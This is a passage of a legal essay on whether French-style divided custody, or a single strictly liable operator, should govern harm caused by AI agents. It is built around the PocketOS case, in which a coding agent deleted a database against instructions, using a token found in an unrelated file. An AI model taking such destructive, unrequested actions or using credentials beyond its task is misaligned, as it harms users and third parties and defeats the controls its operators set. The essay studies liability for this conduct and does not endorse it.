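This assumption can undo much of what Goldman wanted. Suppose a cylinder explodes in a warehouse for unknown reasons. The *Pouyanne* presumption places the cause inside the cylinder and makes the custodian of structure liable. If the court also assumes that the warehouse keeper has both kinds of custody, the keeper pays for a flaw that nobody in the warehouse could have found. The two presumptions protect the victim well, but to avoid liability the keeper must identify a manufacturer or owner, persuade the court that this party kept custody of the structure, and show why the case is exceptional.

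### Hired machines and their drivers

French courts extended the idea of divided custody from things to people in cases about machines hired out with a driver. The employer is whoever has the right to give the driver orders, but a hired driver may take orders from two firms. The machine's owner tells the driver how to operate and maintain it, while the customer says what to move and where.

*Location de véhicule avec chauffeur* (Jourdain, 2007) reports that in decisions of 1962 and 1969 the Cour de cassation accepted that a driver hired out with a vehicle could work for both the firm supplying the vehicle and the firm hiring it, either at the same time or by turns. Jourdain describes this as a transposition of the division between structure and behaviour. The firm whose orders or instructions led to the damage is liable for the driver. A 2001 decision applied similar reasoning in a medical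 case.

The case Jourdain was commenting on shows how much authority a customer needs before this happens. A tanker lorry was delivering liquid gas to a hotel-restaurant when an explosion destroyed the building. A company that marketed gas for Butagaz had hired the lorry with its driver. Under the contract, the lorry's owner controlled the driving, made sure the vehicle met transport standards and supplied a qualified driver. The hiring company chose the type and quantity of goods, the loading and delivery points, and the routes.

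Experts traced the explosion to the driver, who had not followed the safety procedure for unloading. Pressure built up and burst a worn hose, which the driver had failed to report. In October 2006 the Cour de cassation approved the finding that the hiring company was neither the custodian of the lorry nor the driver's employer. It quashed the judgment on a different point, because the appeal court had wrongly treated an accident with the pump of a stationary lorry as a road accident.

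Jourdain agrees with the court on custody. The hiring company had power over the deliveries but not the vehicle, and the cause of the explosion fell under safety and maintenance duties that the owner had kept. The driver had physical hold of the lorry, but only as the owner's employee. A firm can evidently choose every stop on a lorry's round without gaining custody of it, so setting a task is a separate power from controlling how someone carries it out.

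### The objections, and the partial disappearance of the division

French writers have complained about the division for decades. Philippe Malaurie and Laurent Aynès, in a textbook that BIICL cites, call it "discouragingly complex". The complaint has some force for victims. A bystander who knows only that a cylinder exploded may sue the wrong party unless they can work out whether the cause was internal, whether the cylinder counts as a thing with its own dynamism, and whether the maker, the owner or somebody else had custody of its structure.

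Defenders of the division can point to *Pouyanne*, whose presumption deals well with uncertainty about causes because victims no longer have to establish them, but victims can still be unsure who the right defendant is. The 2004 note says the division spares them a "judicial marathon" to find the person responsible, which is hard to accept given the history of the leading cases. The liquid oxygen dispute went to the Cour de cassation twice, more than four years apart. In *Pouyanne*, the injured employee won at first instance, lost on appeal and succeeded in the Cour de cassation, but still had to go before a third court.

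Another objection is that victims no longer need the division to claim against manufacturers. BIICL describes how the courts made other claims easier. In 1972 the Cour de cassation held that delivering a defective product was enough to establish the manufacturer's fault. In the 1990s it developed a strict duty on professional sellers to supply safe goods, which even people who had not bought the goods could rely on. Delebecque considers that custody of structure largely duplicated these claims, which also did not require the product to have a dynamism of its own.

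EU law then came to cover most of the same cases. France implemented the EU's product liability directive in a law of 19 May 1998. Delebecque dates the end of divided custody to 25 April 2002, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that victims could not choose between the directive's rules and national rules with the same basis. In 2018, a French decision barred custody claims against producers for defects in their products.

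The Cour de cassation (2015) decided a product liability case in which a man had exchanged an empty gas cylinder at a supermarket and received propane, although his father's cooker ran on butane. The regulators for the two gases looked alike and fitted both kinds of cylinder. He tested the burners and noticed no problem, but the cylinder exploded the following evening. The court-appointed expert found no manufacturing fault in the cylinder, only a leak in the regulator or where it met the cylinder. The courts still held the product defective, because neither the connection nor the available information would have alerted a user like him to the mistake. Butagaz had to pay €20,000.

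This accident would have been difficult to classify under Goldman's theory. The metal was sound, which points away from structure, and the user had connected the cylinder to the wrong appliance, which points to behaviour. But the way the producer had designed and presented the cylinder made that mistake easy. The court did not have to choose between structure and behaviour, because it could treat the lack of safeguards against a predictable error as a defect.

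In a 2007 comment on a case about a deep fryer, Jourdain wrote that the division had "practically become obsolete". BIICL reports that many other writers also expect it to have little practical effect. That seems right for claims against manufacturers of ordinary goods. The objection is weaker against the underlying idea, because a custodian of structure need not be a producer. The owner of the soya meal was a trader, and the hired-driver cases concern authority over a person's work. A rule's reasoning can also remain sound after a statute replaces the rule in the cases for which judges invented it. Still, anyone who wanted to revive the division would have to overcome the courts' reluctance as well as the European rules, since the restrictive decisions on medicines date from long before the directive.

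### Belgium's refusal and Louisiana's version

The division between structure and behaviour has had a poor reception in Belgian law. Dubuisson (2006), in a note on *Cour de cassation, 1re chambre, 20 mars 2003*, lists it among several unfortunate distinctions that Belgian lawyers have taken from France. For Dubuisson, custody means power over the thing, not over its defect. The custodian needs outward control but need not know how the thing works inside or have the technical skill to find a flaw.

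The decision that prompted the note concerned a ladder that a man had borrowed from his neighbour every year for ten years to pick plums, which the two of them shared. In 1996 one of the ladder's uprights, rotten after years outdoors, broke and he fractured his leg while the neighbour was away on holiday. The Liège appeal court held the neighbour liable as custodian, but the Belgian Cour de cassation quashed the judgment because the facts did not justify that conclusion. The rot was entirely internal to the ladder, yet the dispute depended on who had power over the ladder when it broke. Dubuisson criticises the weight that the court gave to the owner's absence and cautions that the court did not actually rule that the borrower was the custodian.

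Belgian courts also assess custody at the time of the damage rather than when the defect appeared. In a 1994 case about contaminated blood, the Brussels appeal court assessed custody at the time of the transfusion and therefore cleared the Red Cross. Under Goldman's theory, the court would have looked back to whoever controlled the composition of the blood. Dubuisson defends the Belgian rule because a victim may be unable to prove when a defect arose, especially if the thing deteriorated slowly.

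The later Belgian commentator Ronneau (2019), in *La garde de la chose*, describes custody as the "intellectual direction" of a thing. A Liège court applied this approach in 2004 after a basket hanging from a crane fell five or six metres with two workers inside. The court held that the employer alone had custody because it kept the power to give orders about the crane's use, even though the crane operator's specialised skill made it unrealistic for the employer to supervise each manoeuvre. Belgian law thus tolerates a large gap between the custodian's legal power and understanding, whereas Goldman's theory treats that gap as a reason to look for another custodian.

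Courts can also make more than one person answer for a complicated object by dividing the object instead of the custody. In 2004 the Ghent appeal court held a tenant liable as custodian of a staircase that damp had rotted, and the owner liable as custodian of the cellar in which it stood. Dubuisson thinks this was a mistake, because a rotten staircase does not make the cellar abnormal, and the cellar's custodian would have to guarantee everything inside it. The new Article 6.16, as set out by Thiry, has no separate rule for structure.

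Louisiana, whose civil code has French roots, openly adopted the division in its supreme court's *Ross v. La Coste de Monterville* (1987), but made only the guardian of a thing's structure strictly liable. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *Royer v. Citgo Petroleum Corp* (1995), the law presumed that this guardian was the owner, who could rebut the presumption by showing that it neither benefited substantially from the thing nor had any control over it.

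Royer, a construction worker at an oil refinery, had attached himself to the wheel of a valve and was lowering himself when the wheel came off. His employer had assembled the valve badly. Royer sued Citgo, which owned the refinery, and Jacobs, which supervised the expansion work. The claim against Jacobs failed because Jacobs gained very little from the valve and inspected other contractors' work only after they had finished it. Royer did not dispute that Citgo had custody. A French lawyer would probably have assigned custody of the valve's structure to the firm that assembled the valve, but Louisiana law assigned it to the owner that profited from the valve.

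That strict liability ended in 1996, when Louisiana's legislature required victims to show that the custodian knew or should have known of the defect.

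## The case for dividing custody of an AI agent

Many French writers had come to expect little from the division between custody of structure and custody of behaviour, but some returned to it because of AI. In *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA* (2025), a practice sheet for lawyers, the Cour d'appel de Paris suggested that Article 1242 could apply when an AI system in a professional's custody causes damage. It added that, because these systems act autonomously, the division could be used to share liability between the provider and the deployer. The court gave the idea one sentence, called the sheet provisional and noted that there was no settled case law on such disputes.

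*Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter in a French handbook on deploying AI published by Éditions ENI, starts from the rule on things with a dynamism of their own. It would give the designer of an AI system custody of its structure and the user custody of its behaviour. Simonyan's doctoral thesis on French and Armenian law, *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), attributes the same division to a 2014 article by Grégoire Loiseau and Matthieu Bourgeois, but rejects it. In Belgium, Meunier finds the division attractive in theory but unworkable in practice. In Quebec, Vermeys doubts the related idea that the programmer is an agent's real custodian.

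### An agent as a thing with its own dynamism

The case for dividing custody rests on comparing an agent to a gas cylinder, whose carrier cannot see a flaw in the metal. A business that runs an agent on a hosted model chooses the agent's tasks and what it can access, but never sees the model's weights, and could not detect a dangerous tendency in them if it did. If custodians are liable because they could have prevented the harm, as Goldman argued, it makes little sense to hold the business liable for a tendency that only the developer could have trained out. Éditions ENI also argues from fairness that designers have far more mastery over an AI system than the people who use it, and are better able to pay.

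An agent also seems to have the dynamism that French courts require, since PocketOS's agent deleted the database unprompted and against its instructions. A developer's lawyers would probably cite the cigarette case, since an agent, like a cigarette, does nothing until somebody starts it. But a cigarette harms smokers when used as intended, whereas deleting the database was no part of the task PocketOS had set. The breach of instructions is also some evidence of the internal defect that the courts look for.

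The comparison fails when the user asked for the harm. If an agent sends thousands of defamatory emails because a user told it to, the user is like someone who throws an oxygen cylinder at another person, and the harm falls under custody of behaviour.

Even where the comparison is good, it has limited legal force. Simonyan reports that Paris courts have differed on whether something intangible can count as a thing. In 1992 a trial court accepted that a live television image was one, but in 2014 the court of appeal held that nobody can have custody of an email, only of the medium that carries it. French law also bars custody claims against producers for defects in their products, which would protect most developers. For now, custody of structure is mainly a principle that the Cour de cassation or a legislature could adopt.

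### Sorting the layers

The trained weights belong to structure, because the developer fixes them before release and the person handling the agent can neither read nor change them. The user's task belongs to behaviour, but setting a task does not necessarily give the user custody of behaviour. In the tanker case that Jourdain discussed, the customer chose the lorry's loads and stops but did not have custody of the lorry. George's report on Belgian law, *L'adaptation des régimes existants* (2022), notes that an end user may be completely passive or may help to design, train and configure the system. Someone who only types a request into another firm's finished agent is closer to the tanker's customer than to its owner.

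Lawyers could argue either way about four of the layers in between.

| Layer | Argument for structure | Argument for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The builder supplies them with the agent, and the firm running it often cannot see them | They are directions about use, and their author can rewrite them in minutes |
| Tools | Built-in tools fix what the agent is able to do at all | The firm running the agent decides which outside services to connect |
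| Permissions | An outside service designs the options, and their real extent may be hard to see | The firm running the agent issues the credential and can cancel it |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | It changes the weights, and nobody can see by inspection what it changed | The deployer chooses the training examples to suit its own use |

Most of these disputes can be settled by establishing who could change the layer when the damage happened and whether the firm running the agent could see its contents. Instructions and tools are then divided by who supplied them. Cursor's standing instructions and built-in tools belong to structure, while PocketOS's project rules and its choice of what to connect belong to behaviour.

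An agent complicates this because it has more than one maker. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, separates responsibility for the model, for the agent application built on it and for its operation in the real world. The Cour d'appel de Paris refers only to a provider and a deployer, and defines "provider" to include developers of both general-purpose models and complete systems. "Structure" therefore has to cover both Anthropic's model and Cursor's agent, much as the exploding bottle in *Pouyanne* combined one company's glass with another's cider.

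An agent's permissions fit custody of its behaviour better than custody of its structure. Danis, Bouffier and Feigean (2019) argue in *L'intelligence artificielle appliquée au secteur de la finance* that a software publisher might escape liability if the damage came from a configuration error or from unsuitable data that someone else supplied. They were not writing about custody, but the same reasoning would make whoever chooses an agent's settings responsible for them. PocketOS could object that it did not know how much access its token gave, but that objection concerns Railway's system and does not make the token part of the agent's structure.

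Fine-tuning is the hardest to place. Meunier lists it among the deployer's contributions and, in describing how divided custody might work, would make the deployer answer for faulty behaviour that develops during operation. But fine-tuning alters the weights, so it looks like a change to structure whoever does it. A firm that fine-tunes a model should therefore take custody of the structure it has altered. A Florida statute that Vermeys quotes takes a similar approach to cars. If a third party converts an ordinary car into an autonomous one, the original manufacturer is not liable for a defect that the conversion caused, but remains liable for one that was already there.

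Vermeys also quotes a draft resolution of the European Parliament under which a robot's "teacher" would bear more responsibility the longer the robot's "education" had lasted. The Florida test seems better for AI models, because a short round of further training can remove a model's safeguards. When the developer fine-tunes the model on its own servers using the deployer's examples, both contribute to the new structure, and neither test clearly assigns responsibility to one of them.

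### Hosted models and continuing control

Unlike a gas company that has sold a cylinder, the developer of a hosted model still has powers over its product when the damage occurs. It can update the model, watch how customers use it and suspend their access. Custody of structure therefore fits the *Franck* test better for these developers than it did for manufacturers.

Simonyan finds that each of the three powers is split. The customer uses an AI system to get work done, but its producer also uses it to collect data. The user gives it commands, while the designer's rules still govern how it operates. Control is split too, because the designer can prevent some harm in advance through the code, and the user can switch off a robot that malfunctions. Simonyan also cites Anne-Sophie Choné-Grimaldi and Philippe Glaser, who observe that the manufacturer or designer is the one competent to change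 the program through updates.

One can reasonably argue that the developer of a hosted model shares custody of behaviour as well. Anthropic's servers generated the text that became the deletion command. A developer that screens requests while agents are running both builds its model and supervises how people use it. The case of the steamship *Lamoricière* showed that a firm can have custody without directing each step.

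However, the developer sees only the text that reaches it, and its power to cut off a customer lets it end a use but not direct it. It would be sensible to give the developer a share in custody of behaviour only for harmful acts that it could recognise and block during a run, such as an agent writing fraudulent invoices for hundreds of strangers. The PocketOS deletion is a harder case. The command did not show what was at stake, but the model must have received the text in which the agent picked up a token from an unrelated file. A developer that chose not to look would still have this share of custody, because custody is a power that its holder has even when not using it.

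The publisher of open weights has none of these powers, so it cannot have custody of behaviour. Whether it keeps custody of structure depends on the theory. Under Goldman's theory, it would be responsible for flaws in the weights it published, as a manufacturer is for a bad weld. Under the *Franck* test, custody would pass to the firm that runs the copy. The test in *Oxygène liquide* was whether the holder could both supervise and control all the elements of the thing. A firm with a downloaded model meets only half of that test, because it can alter the weights but is hardly better than anyone else at finding out what is wrong with them.

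### When custody passes to the user

A deployer that supplies an agent to a customer may want to claim that custody passed too. In a doctoral thesis on robots, *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique*, Guegan (2016) explains that custody passes only if the new holder has acquired full mastery of the thing. Guegan recommends a loan or hire contract that gives the other party every means of preventing harm, but warns that the thing's complexity can itself prevent the transfer.

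To have custody of an agent, the user would need working controls, such as the power to restrict its tools and permissions and to require approval before certain actions. In a thesis, Guegan imagines a robot that has to send its custodian a code and wait for authorisation before it acts. Guegan also notes that a robot looking after an elderly person has to be able to call for help after a fall without asking first. Many tasks are worth giving to an agent only because nobody has to approve each step, and a user who gives up approvals for that reason keeps less of the control that custody requires.

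The user would also need a warning. Simonyan describes a 1993 decision in which the Cour de cassation held that a professional owner keeps custody of a thing it hands over if it did not mention a risk that it must have known about and that the recipient could not normally have foreseen. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would not be enough, because most users already know that. A deployer of a coding agent would have to warn users that the agent may run destructive commands despite instructions not to, that it may use any credential it finds, and that some of its actions cannot be undone.

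Simonyan objects that this ruling brings fault back into a form of liability that is not supposed to depend on it. That is fair, but the effect on victims is small, because the owner has to prove the transfer and, without a warning, custody stays with the owner.

Contracts can help show who had which powers. The *Guide de mise en œuvre de l'AI Act* (2025) from Numeum, a French trade body for digital companies, advises the parties to specify a system's purpose, its permitted and forbidden uses, and technical safeguards such as filters. A clause that merely names the user as custodian would carry much less weight, because judges look at the actual circumstances.

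A case about a flying club shows how transferring custody can limit liability. Simonyan reports that passengers sued the club under Article 1242 after an air accident. In 2007 the Cour de cassation held that the club could be liable only as custodian of the aircraft's structure, and the aircraft had been in perfect condition at take-off. A deployer would find it hard to show that an agent was in perfect condition at the handover, because an agent can pass every test beforehand and still contain the tendency that later causes the damage.

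### The PocketOS deletion under divided custody

Suppose a stranded motorist sues, and a court accepts that the agent is a thing and that custody of it can be divided. The court must then decide whether the damage came from the agent's structure or its behaviour. PocketOS had set an ordinary task and banned destructive commands, so the unrequested deletion suggests structure. But PocketOS had also left the token in a file the agent could read, which suggests behaviour.

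The agent needed the token to reach the database, and it would not have used the token without its tendency to act on its own initiative. The fairest result would be to hold both custodians liable. Guegan describes how, under French law, when two drones collide and injure a pedestrian, each custodian owes the victim the full amount, and the one who pays can normally recover half from the other. A court could extend this rule to two custodians of one thing, although under Goldman's theory it would choose between them. If it had to choose, the custodian of the structure would be the better choice, because the deletion went against everything PocketOS had asked for. The *Pouyanne* presumption would lead to the same result if the cause remained unclear.

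The motorist would still need to know whose structure it was. Anthropic trained the model that generated the command, and Cursor built the software that passed it on. The evidence points to Anthropic if the same model also ignores such bans in other companies' agents, and to Cursor if it ignores them only in Cursor's. Railway would not be a custodian of the agent and could be liable only for its own storage system, as a second thing that contributed to the damage.

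If Cursor had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, the publisher could not have corrected the model or stopped the run. Cursor would have had every power that it and Anthropic shared in the real incident. Cursor would most naturally have custody of the whole structure, though under Goldman's theory the publisher might still be responsible for a flaw in the original weights.

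If PocketOS, the deployer, had fine-tuned the model on records of its engineers' clean-up work, in which deleting old storage volumes was routine, the tendency to delete would be PocketOS's own addition. PocketOS would then have custody of that part of the structure as well as of behaviour. Under the Florida test, the developer would remain liable only if the model already had the same tendency before fine-tuning.

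In the real incident, PocketOS was both the user and the firm running the agent, so switching off approvals would only strengthen the claim that it had custody of the agent's behaviour. The result could change if PocketOS had hired an independent contractor who ran the agent with their own settings. A contractor who turned off approval for destructive commands despite a specific warning would probably have custody of behaviour. Without the warning, the 1993 decision suggests that custody would stay with the professional who supplied the agent.

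**An employee acting under orders.** PocketOS would keep custody if one of its engineers had started the agent on a manager's instructions. According to Guegan, an employer has custody even when the thing belongs to the employee. The Cour de cassation held in 1973 that the employer becomes the custodian if the employee uses the thing in the employer's interest and for the assigned work. An engineer who used a personal subscription to a coding agent for PocketOS's work would therefore not be the agent's custodian. That reasoning would not cover an engineer who ran the agent on a private project.

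### Objections to the division

Meunier's most practical objection is that several parties produce an agent's behaviour together. The provider chooses the network's architecture, the initial training data and the training settings. The deployer connects the system to its business, feeds it data and sometimes fine-tunes it, and the user's requests influence each output. Meunier argues that nobody can tell which part of a wrong output comes from the original model and which from its interaction with the data it receives in use. Whether that is true depends on how well investigators can trace an agent's errors. But joint production is not a decisive objection by itself, because French courts still ask whose instructions led to the damage when a driver hired out with a lorry works under two firms' instructions.

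Meunier also argues that nobody in the chain has use, direction and control together, and cites a 1991 decision in which the Belgian Cour de cassation required a custodian to have effective power of supervision, direction and control. This is a better argument against giving one custodian the whole agent than against dividing custody. But it exposes a weakness in the case for division, because Goldman had two custodians in mind and an agent may need three or four.

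Simonyan objects from the opposite direction, arguing that an AI system's behaviour mostly follows from what its designer built, so the designer has custody of both structure and behaviour and there is nothing to divide. This argument seems to depend on two meanings of "behaviour". Engineers use the word for what a system does, whereas custody of behaviour concerns how a person handles a thing. A cylinder's explosion is behaviour in the engineers' sense, but it falls under custody of structure. If an agent's harmful acts mostly come from its training, the developer will be liable more often as custodian of structure, but the deployer's choices about tokens and approvals remain a separate matter.

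The last objection is that an AI system can change after deployment without anyone intervening. The lawyer Étienne Wéry, whom Guegan quotes, calls autonomy "the antithesis of custody". Developers might also rely on a 2013 Cour de cassation decision about search suggestions. The court described the process as automatic and its results as random, and found that the suggestions did not express the search engine operator's will. Simonyan replies that the case was about fault, and that even limited control can support custody.

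It also matters whether use changes the model itself. An agent like PocketOS's does not retrain its model while it works, so the weights stay the same until the developer updates them. Use changes the agent's memory and the text in its context, which the deployer and user can often inspect. Systems that learn from use are harder cases. Vermeys gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016 because users had flooded it with offensive material. The algorithm worked as intended, but Microsoft had chosen to let strangers train it. That choice falls under structure, and it makes the developer's custody easier to justify even though nobody at Microsoft controlled the individual messages.

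Simonyan would prefer to borrow the French rule on animals, under which the owner or user is liable even if the animal has strayed or escaped. Drawing partly on the jurist Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, Simonyan would treat whoever starts the AI system as its custodian, even if they then lose control of it. Victims would find this rule simpler, but it would make PocketOS pay for a flaw in a model it could not inspect, which dividing custody was meant to prevent.

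### Developer and deployer as joint custodians

Treating the developer and deployer as joint custodians of the whole agent would also avoid sorting the layers. Each would be liable to the victim for the full loss and could then claim a contribution from the other. Meunier considers this and points out that the victim would not have to identify the "real" custodian in advance.

Existing law gives little support for dividing custody, because French courts reserve joint custody for people who hold the same powers. Simonyan gives the examples of co-owners of a robot and a group of people who use an industrial robot on equal terms. Meunier concedes that a developer's control and a deployer's are not equivalent. Meunier relies on Belgian case law on the common parts of apartment buildings as a precedent, but in the 2010 decision cited for it, the custodian was the association of co-owners, a single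 body. That decision does not show that separate companies can be joint custodians.

Joint custody would still be much better for the motorist, who could recover full damages from any one of PocketOS, Anthropic or Cursor. Under divided custody, a motorist who sued PocketOS could lose because the court traced the deletion to the model, and then have to file a new suit against Anthropic or Cursor.

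The drawback of joint custody is that a developer would have to guarantee losses caused by deployers. Anthropic would be a custodian of every agent run on its hosted models, including one to which a deployer had knowingly given an unlimited token, and it would bear the whole loss if the deployer was insolvent. A publisher of open weights could not sensibly be a joint custodian, since it has no control left to share. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by publishing a model instead of hosting it, although it would then be unable to correct the model. Divided custody creates a weaker incentive to publish, because the developer of a hosted model does not answer for the deployer's mistakes.

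Dividing custody could still be useful after the victim has been paid. Under the drone rule, Anthropic and PocketOS would normally each bear half the loss, whatever caused it. A court could instead set their shares by how much of the damage came from the model and how much from the way PocketOS had set up the agent. The companies, with access to the logs and contracts, would argue about structure and behaviour between themselves, and the motorist would not have to wait for the outcome.

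## The case for one responsible operator

Under both divided and joint custody, a stranded motorist has several companies to consider as possible sources of compensation. A legislature could instead name one party that must pay the victim regardless of what made the agent go wrong, and let that party recover the money from anyone else who contributed. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee requested, makes a detailed case for such a rule. Bertolini, a professor of private law, proposes strict liability for a single operator, meaning the person or company that controls an AI system's operation and benefits from it.

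### Control, benefit and uncertain causes

Control matters because whoever has it can reduce the risk. Benefit matters because, under an old maxim, whoever enjoys the advantages of an activity should also bear its disadvantages. French custody also depends on control, but the custodian need not profit from the thing. Bertolini's operator would be liable even after taking every precaution, and could not plead that the system had acted autonomously. Force majeure would be the only firm defence, although Bertolini would consider another where the victim had been totally reckless. Bertolini had already called for a "single entry point for litigation" in a 2020 study with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.

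Bertolini's main reason is that the cause of an accident involving AI is often too difficult or too expensive to establish. In one example, a man who has lost both arms drives an adapted car with a bionic prosthesis that uses AI to interpret his nerve signals. The car leaves the road and he dies. The prosthesis may have misread a signal, a technician may have serviced it badly, or the driver may have made a mistake or missed a service appointment. Each explanation points to a different defendant, and often a different rule of liability. The PocketOS deletion is easier to reconstruct because Crane and Railway agree on the essential events, but it is still hard to say how much the model, Cursor's software and the token each contributed.

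The cost of investigating a failure is a particular problem when each victim has lost little. A motorist who lost a morning and a taxi fare will not pay an expert to examine an AI model, so without a simple rule about who is liable, the motorist bears the loss. An operator that knows in advance what it is liable for can insure against many such claims together and include the premium in its prices.

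Bertolini argues that joint liability would not solve the problem of uncertain causes. In the standard textbook case, two hunters fire in the same direction and a bullet hits a third person, but nobody knows which hunter fired it. Both did something dangerous, so there is a good argument for making both pay. Bertolini suggests that an accident involving AI may be more like not knowing whether the victim was shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. A firm whose maintenance work had nothing to do with the accident has no responsibility to share.

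That argument is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can make every operator liable simply for being an operator. Bertolini answers that each operator would then have to insure against all the damage the system might do, including accidents that operator could not have caused. This duplication of insurance is a more persuasive objection, and it applies equally to making the developer and deployer joint custodians.

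However, Bertolini does not insist on one operator per system. For consistency with the AI Act, Bertolini prefers to make both the provider and the deployer strictly liable, each for its own activity, and argues that simple facts will show which of them must pay for a given accident. Bertolini also leaves open making them jointly liable to give victims more protection. The rule would cover only high-risk systems, because the legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush.

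### Frontend and backend operators

Bertolini took the concept of the operator from the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and included a draft. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and an essential support service, so it also has some control over the risk. Control here includes any action that influences how the system operates.

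Operators of high-risk systems, which the Commission would list, would be strictly liable and would have to be insured. They would pay at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain economic losses. For other systems, the law would presume the operator was at fault. To escape liability, the operator would have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. It would still have to pay if a hacker had interfered with the system and could not be found or had no money.

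The frontend and backend operators resemble Goldman's two custodians. The frontend operator generally decides how to use the system, like the custodian of behaviour, while the backend operator shapes the technology, like the custodian of structure. But a backend operator must have a continuing role, which excludes a company that publishes a model's weights and does nothing further, though not the developer of a hosted model. Goldman's theory might still apply to the excluded company.

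The two schemes also use control for different purposes. Goldman used it to choose who is liable. Under Parliament's draft, each operator owes the victim the full amount, and degrees of control matter only when the operators divide the liability among themselves. If one cannot pay its share, the others cover the shortfall. Victims would therefore get most of the benefit of a single defendant without the law having to choose one. Bertolini nevertheless regards having several operators as the draft's main weakness, because its definition of an operator could cover a car's manufacturer, its mechanic and the company that provides its network connection.

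An exception in the draft could leave only one operator. A backend operator that counts as a producer under the EU's product liability directive is liable under that directive instead. The exception mattered less in 2020, when it was unclear whether software was a product. But the revised directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the EU revived Parliament's draft and linked it to the revised directive, Anthropic and Cursor would probably fall under the exception, leaving PocketOS as the only operator.

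### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Instead of adopting Parliament's idea, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that kept fault as the basis of liability and tried to make fault-based claims easier to win. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed a causal link. A motorist could have obtained records from Cursor or Anthropic this way, but would still have had to base the claim on somebody's fault.

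On 11 February 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a Paris summit shortly before, but that the proposal already had poor prospects. The withdrawal became official on 6 October.

Bertolini finished the study in July, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, and recommended turning the proposal into a strict liability rule for high-risk systems. Bertolini's second choice was a fault-based rule under which the operator would have to prove that it had met specific duties. Bertolini thought that adopting the proposal unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because it would do little for victims and make better legislation harder to pass later. Without an EU rule, each country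 would develop its own. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) confirmed in January that fault-based claims over AI now generally depend on national law.

### The keeper of a car

Parliament justified the operator's liability by comparing the operator to a car owner. Civil-law countries commonly make the keepers of cars and animals liable without fault, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes, while England applies a demanding version of negligence to car accidents.

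The comparison with cars fits the victim's position well. An injured pedestrian has no contract with the car's keeper and should not have to find out whether the brakes or the driver failed. The keeper decided to put the car on the road, benefits from its use and can insure it. PocketOS likewise put the agent to work for its own benefit, and the motorists at the rental counters had no contract with PocketOS.

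But an agent acting online may have no equivalent of a number plate to identify its operator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, warns that a user can hide behind a shell company or run an open model that requires no account. The motorists could trace PocketOS through the rental firms, but a person defrauded by an anonymous agent might have nobody to sue. A firm that pays for access to a hosted model also has to wait for the developer to fix any fault in it, whereas a car owner can have faulty brakes repaired at a garage.

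Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because the person inside may do little more than choose a destination. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The Act is a good precedent for having one party pay first. It also suggests that someone who only gives a finished agent a task should not count as its operator.

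The responsible operator need not be the deployer, even if it is not the user. Liability for a driverless car can move from the occupant to the owner, the insurer or the manufacturer, and the choice may affect the technology. Bertolini suggests that if manufacturers always had to pay, they might build driverless cars without a steering wheel, while making owners pay could lead to a different design. Similarly, a model developer that had to pay for every accident might give deployers much less freedom to choose an agent's tools and permissions.

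### The keeper of an animal

Animals raise the question of how much control strict liability requires. *The AI Liability Puzzle* bases strict liability on the ability to control a source of danger, yet Parliament's resolution mentions animals as a risk beyond the defendant's control. Both are partly right, because a farmer cannot control a bull's temper but can choose the field and maintain the fence. PocketOS likewise could not change the model's tendencies, but it could have kept a powerful token where the agent could not access it.

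Krook, who writes mainly about criminal law, proposes adapting England's *Animals Act 1971* to AI agents. The user would be the agent's "keeper" and would be strictly liable if it belonged to a "dangerous species". That category might include agents with known criminal tendencies, agents without safeguards, and open models that nobody had tested for dangerous behaviour. Krook admits that an agent may behave well until it does harm, in which case the user would not have known of the danger and would not be liable.

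The Act is stricter than Krook's version, since the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even if they didn't know of the danger. The keeper of any other animal is liable if they knew of a characteristic that made the damage likely, or likely to be severe. That characteristic must be unusual for the species, or normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

Under a similar law for agents, most cases would depend on whether the agent was classed as a dangerous species. If coding agents were, PocketOS would have to pay. Otherwise, a motorist would have to show that PocketOS knew the agent might respond to an obstacle by using a credential it happened to find. PocketOS's ban on destructive commands suggests it knew that agents sometimes issue them, but not that it knew they might use credentials in this way.

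Under the Act, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. This rule would be well worth copying, because a deployer could then not escape liability by saying that its agent had got out of control. But the Act does not guarantee a single defendant, since both the owner and the person in possession are keepers.

The larger problem with the comparison is that an animal has no developer. Nobody trains every dog of a breed or can change all their temperaments with one update. Making the keeper pay is easier to accept when no manufacturer could have prevented the harm.

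### Who operated the PocketOS agent

Neither proposal would clearly have made anyone strictly liable for the deletion, because a coding agent used on car-rental software does not obviously count as high-risk. Bertolini would leave systems that are not high-risk to national law, while Parliament's draft would presume that PocketOS was at fault. PocketOS would struggle to prove that it had put the agent into operation properly, because it had left the token in a file. But the draft covers purely economic losses only when they result from significant harm to a person's interests, and a lost morning would probably not be enough.

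Even if a legislature extended strict liability to all agents and to the motorists' losses, it would still have to decide which company was the operator.

| Candidate | What it controlled | How it benefited | Argument against choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
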